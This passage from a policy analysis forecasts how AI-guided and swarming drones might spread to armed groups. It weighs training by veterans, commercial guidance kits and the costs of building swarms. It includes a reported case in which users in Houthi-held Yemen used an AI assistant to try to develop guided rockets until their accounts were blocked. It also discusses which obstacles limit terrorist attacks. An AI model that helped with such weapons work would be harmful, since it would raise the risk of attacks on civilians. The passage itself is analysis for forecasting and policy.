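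| Obstacles left | Obstacles independent | Same 100 people overcome all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the middle column, removing the first obstacle adds nine capable people and removing the last adds 900, although both obstacles were equally hard. The right-hand column is more worrying for a forecaster. Removing the first two obstacles leaves the number of capable people unchanged, so observers might conclude that the technology does not matter, but removing the last multiplies that number by ten.

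Real obstacles fall between these columns, since an engineer is better than most people at several steps but may still be unable to get explosives. They also tend to shrink gradually instead of vanishing. Even so, a long period with few attacks is weak evidence that attacks will stay rare after the next improvement.

Misuse will jump only if an improvement removes the obstacle that remains. For a small cell, that obstacle is probably getting a working explosive, and guidance software doesn't help with that. For very large attacks, it may be organisation. *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (Ruberry, 2026) cites analysts who think the global jihadist movement is too fractured to repeat anything as sophisticated as the attacks of 11 September 2001, though they also warn that new technologies pose equally dangerous threats. If they are right about organisation, AI would have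 to replace planners and recruiters as well as pilots before such groups could mount attacks on that scale.

### Spread through veterans and trainers

Autonomous drones may spread the way piloted ones often have, through people who learned to use them in a war. Ukraine alone trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. If one in 5,000 of them later taught an armed group, that would be about ten instructors, about half the number of experienced operators Ukraine reportedly sent to HTS.

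War veterans have seldom become terrorists at home. Kempkey and colleagues cite a study by Thomas Hegghammer, which found that at most one in nine Western jihadists who had fought abroad came back and joined a plot. But their plots were more likely to kill people, which fits the prediction that experience raises the success rate.

Skills can spread quickly through teaching. If each instructor trains ten people a year and one of those ten becomes an instructor, the number of instructors doubles every year and grows 32-fold in five years. Few groups have come close to that rate, probably because instructors die, leave or are busy fighting. So far, veterans have passed on flying skills but not knowledge of AI.

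If this expectation is right, groups with foreign instructors or returning veterans should be the first to use guidance software regularly, and their neighbours and allies should follow over several years. If groups without such contacts start using it just as early, access to teachers is not the main obstacle.

### Spread through ready-made guidance

Finished products could spread much faster, as camera quadcopters did, because the buyer needs less skill. But Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the Ukrainian company Twist Robotics, says in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* that AI-guided drones first came into large-scale use in March 2024 and that interest had collapsed by June. He says another company had sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training, and units that set them up badly concluded that the guidance did not work. Sakharchuk sells a rival product,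 so he has a reason to blame a competitor. But if soldiers with workshops and colleagues had this much trouble, an isolated cell would probably have had more.

Terminal guidance was common on Ukrainian FPV drones by October 2025, so poor kits delayed its spread by little more than a year. A forecast that assumes poor products won't improve is unlikely to hold for long.

Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, predicted that by 2027 people would be "fully or partially removed" from controlling weapons and from deciding what they attack. Russia's target-selecting drones arguably achieved partial removal in 2026. Full removal looks unlikely by the end of 2027, since nearly every drone in Ukraine still had a pilot as of August 2026. Zaluzhnyi's forecast was about the war with Russia, but it matters for armed groups because they could buy, capture or copy whatever armies mass-produce.

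Some sceptics' forecasts from the time have proved less accurate than Zaluzhnyi's. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's committee on artificial intelligence, expected the direct effect of AI on the battlefield to "remain minimal for Ukraine". Within about a year, Ukrainian drones with AI guidance were repeatedly hitting Russian supply convoys.

An AI assistant might also supply the training that the cheap kits lacked. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that users in northern Yemen, which the Houthis control, had tried to develop advanced missiles with Claude. In Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says Yemen Fighters Used Claude AI To Build Guided Rockets, Missiles* (2026), the company describes a cell with three weapons programmes. *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI* (El Deeb, 2026) reports that the cell tested a guided rocket and that, when the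 test failed, the users went back to Claude to find out why. Anthropic blocked the accounts and said the users had not fielded a working device. A member of the Houthis' political bureau called it "unreasonable and illogical" that the group would rely on open sources to develop weapons.

It is hard to tell how much the chatbot helped, because the only known test failed and the users lost access before anyone could see whether the next one would work. They were also working on missiles, which are harder to build than small drones, so their failure is weak evidence of how a group with a simpler project would do.

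The clearest sign of rapid spread would be the same guidance product turning up in wreckage from unrelated groups in several countries within a year or two of going on sale. The forecast of rapid spread would be wrong if a reliable product stayed cheap and easy to buy for several years but only groups with their own engineers used it.

### Little change

Armed groups may not need autonomy. Russell made this argument while promoting *Slaughterbots*, telling Crowder that someone making small quantities "may as well pilot them" because human pilots would be more effective for the time being and a few dozen drones would not need many pilots. He thought autonomy would be necessary only for an attacker who wanted to launch tens of thousands.

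The record since 2017 mostly supports Russell on this point, because armed groups in the Sahel and Colombia have greatly expanded their attacks using drones flown by human pilots.

But Russell compared pilots with software only on skill and numbers, and left out two other reasons to want autonomy. Jamming can make even a good pilot useless, as it did for many of Myanmar's resistance groups, and a lone attacker may want to be far away when the drone strikes. Russell was also describing 2017 when he said people were the better pilots, and software has improved a good deal relative to them since then.

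This expectation would be wrong if groups adopted autonomous drones where piloted drones still get through easily, since that would mean they see some other advantage in them. It would gain support if groups facing heavy jamming could buy good guidance software but chose fibre-optic drones, mortars or roadside bombs instead. Myanmar is a good place to watch because its resistance groups face jamming and have a strong reason to overcome it.

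### Swarms

True swarms, whose drones coordinate with each other, are the main reason to think autonomy could make attacks much more severe. By the time Zaluzhnyi's forecast appeared in Euromaidan Press, Ukrainian forces had flown more than a hundred missions with software from the company Swarmer. A person chooses the target, and the drones determine which of them strikes first and what to do if one fails. Kempkey and colleagues call this the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat, and say nobody has yet seen a swarm choose its own targets in operational use.

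Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek have warned that swarms could deliver chemical, biological or radiological agents. That would increase the severity of an attack more than any improvement in accuracy. But a group would first need to obtain the agent, and swarm software does not help with that.

A non-state group would find it very hard to assemble a swarm like the one in the film. At $500 each, 10,000 drones would cost $5 million without explosives. If they were as unreliable as the ones Jajcay's team received, 2,500 would not take off. A group that did not control territory would also find it difficult to buy and store so many without attracting attention.

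Smaller swarms are more plausible, and software to coordinate them could ease a shortage of drones by reducing the number of pilots a group has to train. A person struggles to operate more than five drones at once, according to Euromaidan Press, while software might control hundreds. Even at five drones per person, the attack at Gao would have needed five operators instead of 18. If training uses up ten drones per pilot, as Lyammouri and Milnes estimate, 13 fewer pilots would have saved about 130 drones, or five times as many as the separatists launched. Learning to run a swarm would use up some drones too, but groups that are short of drones may still gain more from coordination software than groups that are short of pilots.

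The number of drones per pilot is a better sign of whether software coordinated an attack than the total number of drones, because a group can launch more drones by finding more pilots. At Gao there were about 1.4 drones per pilot. If investigators find that two or three people carried out an attack with 20 or 30 drones, software probably did most of the coordination.
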